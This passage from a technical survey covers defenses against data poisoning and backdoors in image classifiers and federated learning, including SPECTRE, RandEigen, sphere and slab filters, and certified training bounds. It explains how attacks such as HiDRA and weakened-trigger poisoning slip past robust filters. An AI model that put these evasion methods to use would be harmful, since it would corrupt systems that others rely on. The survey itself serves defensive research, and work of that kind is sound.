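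Rescaling with the ordinary covariance would fail, because that covariance includes the poison, so rescaling would set the variance to 1 in both directions. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs cases in which filtering without rescaling, or with the ordinary covariance, never reduces the share of poison.

The full method trains a network on the submitted images, extracts features from a middle layer, and reduces them to fewer dimensions. It then rescales the features and scores the images in the attacker's target class. The score gives the most weight to directions with excess variance but doesn't rely on a single direction, since an attacker can spread the poison over several. The defender removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned images and retrains.

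One attack on CIFAR-10 changed a single pixel in 125 training images and labeled them as the target class, which had 5,000 clean images. The attacker's trigger then succeeded 63% of the time. The older defense failed when there were between 64 and 256 poisoned images, and it strengthened the backdoor by discarding clean images. SPECTRE removed the backdoor at every amount tested, though it sometimes missed poisoned images. In a two-pixel version of the attack with 250 poisoned images, 30 remained after filtering.

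The theorem behind SPECTRE covers only the estimates of the clean mean and covariance. It assumes that clean features follow a Gaussian distribution and that the number of examples is at least proportional to d²/q², where d is the number of features and q is the fraction of poisoned data. With 4,096 features and 5% poison, d²/q² is nearly 7 billion. With the features reduced to 60 dimensions, it is still 1.4 million, and the researchers report that the defense can fail completely at 60 dimensions. SPECTRE chooses the number of dimensions automatically, but the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

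*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, another version of the paper with the failed-rescaling examples, proves in a simplified setting that a model trained on data filtered by SPECTRE doesn't learn the backdoor. The guarantee covers the filter, but the proof doesn't extend to the image networks in the experiments.

### Attacks on robust filters

Choudhary and colleagues attack the robust averages that developers may use to combine gradients when training a network. The spectral filters they study allow variance up to nine times the clean limit. If 20% of the gradients are malicious, an attacker can place them together about 7 standard deviations from the clean mean and shift the average by 1.4 standard deviations without triggering the filter.

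A shift of that size is within the theoretical bound. The HiDRA attack does more damage by exploiting the time needed to find the direction of greatest variance. The standard calculation takes time proportional to d³, which is impractical for a network with millions of weights, so practical versions split each gradient into chunks and filter them separately. An attacker who shifts each of 1,000 chunks by 1.4 shifts the whole gradient by 1.4 × √1,000 ≈ 44. The total shift therefore grows with √d again, although the theorem still holds for each chunk.

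With 20% of gradients corrupted, the HiDRA attack cut accuracy in several tests from over 80% to below 10%. Earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5%. An attacker may have this much control over gradients in federated learning, where outside participants send them directly, but someone who can only submit training examples has less. The attack is also less relevant to centroid filters, because standard software can compute the covariance of 784 or even 5,166 features without splitting them up.

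*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) offers a response called RandEigen, a randomized spectral filter whose running time is roughly proportional to the number of gradients times their length. It ran more than 300 times faster than the earlier filter on gradients with over 8,000 entries, so a defender has less need to split them. Its random threshold also makes it harder for an attacker to place poison just inside the limit.

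Backdoor attackers can instead make poisoned images blend in with clean ones. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) put triggers on some images but leave their labels correct, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image. The attack uses several weakened triggers in training to scatter the poison, and the full trigger afterward to keep the backdoor effective. Qi and colleagues report that this gets past defenses that expect poisoned and clean features to separate, including SPECTRE.

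SPECTRE has also had mixed results against an attack on dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic examples. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that SPECTRE detected the poison in some tests but couldn't separate it from clean examples on CIFAR-10.

### Would a robust centroid repair the slab?

A sphere or slab with robust centroids is still data-dependent, but the attacker can't move it as far. Suppose each estimated centroid is guaranteed to lie within η of the true one, and the thresholds r and s don't depend on the poison. Any point that passes the fitted sphere is then within r + η of its true centroid. If D is the distance between the true centroids, any point that passes both filters also satisfies

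|⟨x − μ, μ − μ′⟩| ≤ s + η(D + 2r + 4η).

These two limits define a fixed set that contains every point the attacker could get past the filter. The 2017 bound, computed over this larger set, would also apply to the fitted filter, with the same approximations as before.

How useful the bound is depends on η. In the example with 10,000 features, let r = 100 and D = 10, and suppose the attacker puts all the poison (ε = 0.03) into one of two equal-sized classes. If the missing constant is 1, spectral filtering gives η = √0.057 ≈ 0.24. The sphere's radius grows only from 100 to 100.24, but the slab grows by about 5 units on each side, half the distance between the centroids. With ordinary averages, η could be 6, and the slab would exclude nothing that the sphere allowed.

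A robust centroid works well for the sphere but only partly repairs the slab. The centroid's error doesn't grow with the number of features, but the sphere's radius does, and a small tilt of the slab matters more for points farther out. The defender can reduce this risk by also discarding the points that the spectral filter rejected when it estimated the centroids. Many of the most harmful points would probably be among them, but the calculation above doesn't show how much this would help.

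The theory also doesn't cover the attack that caused 40% error on MNIST-1-7. At ε = 0.3, the poison can make up 37.5% of a class. The proof for the randomized filter allows the filter to remove up to a fraction 6q of the honest points, which is a meaningful limit only if q is below one sixth. Robust estimation is still possible in principle while poison is a minority, but this guarantee doesn't apply at this level of poisoning.

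Sever looks for points that affect the model, wherever they lie relative to the centroids, so it may be more useful on IMDB, where even the oracle filter failed.

### Bounds on training as a whole

Ideally, a certificate for a deployed system would cover every step from data submission to the final model, including any filtering. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* covers training. Its method keeps lower and upper bounds on every weight. At each update, it calculates the range of gradients that up to n poisoned examples per batch could produce and widens the bounds to match. If all weights within the final bounds give the same prediction for a test example, no permitted attack can change that prediction.

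The method behind this guarantee does not use a filter. When the attacker can add arbitrary examples, it requires gradient clipping, which caps how much any example can contribute to an update. Like a filter, clipping limits the influence of poisoned examples, but it does not require deciding which examples are suspicious.

In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a classifier on retinal scans, with 3,000 scans from a possibly poisoned class in each batch of 6,000. When the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the attacker could change about 600 of the 3,000 labels. The guarantees were weaker when the attacker could also change the images. The bounds are loose partly because the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack could achieve.

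A defender could in principle combine a filter with a training certificate by counting how many examples the poison might change in the filtered data. In the earlier decoy example, 60 poisoned points added 57 examples to the filtered class: 7 poisoned points that survived and 50 honest points that the filter would otherwise have removed. A certificate that allowed 57 additions would cover this case. But if the poison also moved the centroid, the filter might change its decision on many more honest points, and the defender would need a proven limit on that number.

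Filtering doesn't always improve a model's robustness. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) estimates how much an attacker must change the training data to alter one chosen prediction. Cleaning the data with a nearest-neighbor method raised the average estimate on 2 of 15 datasets and lowered it on the other 13.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches the model learn and chooses each poisoned point in response. At every step, the next example is poisoned with probability ε. The certificate limits the attacker's average loss over the long run. It uses a function h that assigns a number to each possible set of weights θ. If θ′ is the next set of weights, the bound is the largest possible value of

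ℓ(θ) + E[h(θ′)] − h(θ),

over all weights θ and all permitted poisoned points, where ℓ is the loss the attacker wants to raise and E denotes an average over the random choice of the next example. Over a long run, the changes in h cancel out and leave the average loss. Any suitable h gives a valid bound, so the method searches for one that makes the bound low, much as the 2017 method searches over models.

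Bose and colleagues tested this on linear classifiers with hinge loss, at poison rates of 1% to 5%. None of the attacks they tried raised the loss above the certified bound. The calculation needs the clean data distribution, which a defender doesn't know in advance. They therefore chose the learning rate and regularization using other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9, before testing on 1 and 7.

This guarantee models outlier detection only as a fixed set of permitted poisoned points. In the classification experiments, the set contains every feature vector of length at most 1. In the theorem on estimating a mean, it is a sphere around the true mean, which is again an oracle filter.

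The general theorem could handle a filter that changes with the data, because it places no restrictions on the learning rule. The defender could treat the filter's current centroid as part of θ and have the rule ignore any point the filter rejects. The certificate would then cover poison that moves the filter as well as poison that changes the model. However, the bound would be difficult to compute. Bose and colleagues have worked out practical versions only for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers, and neither includes a filter of this kind.
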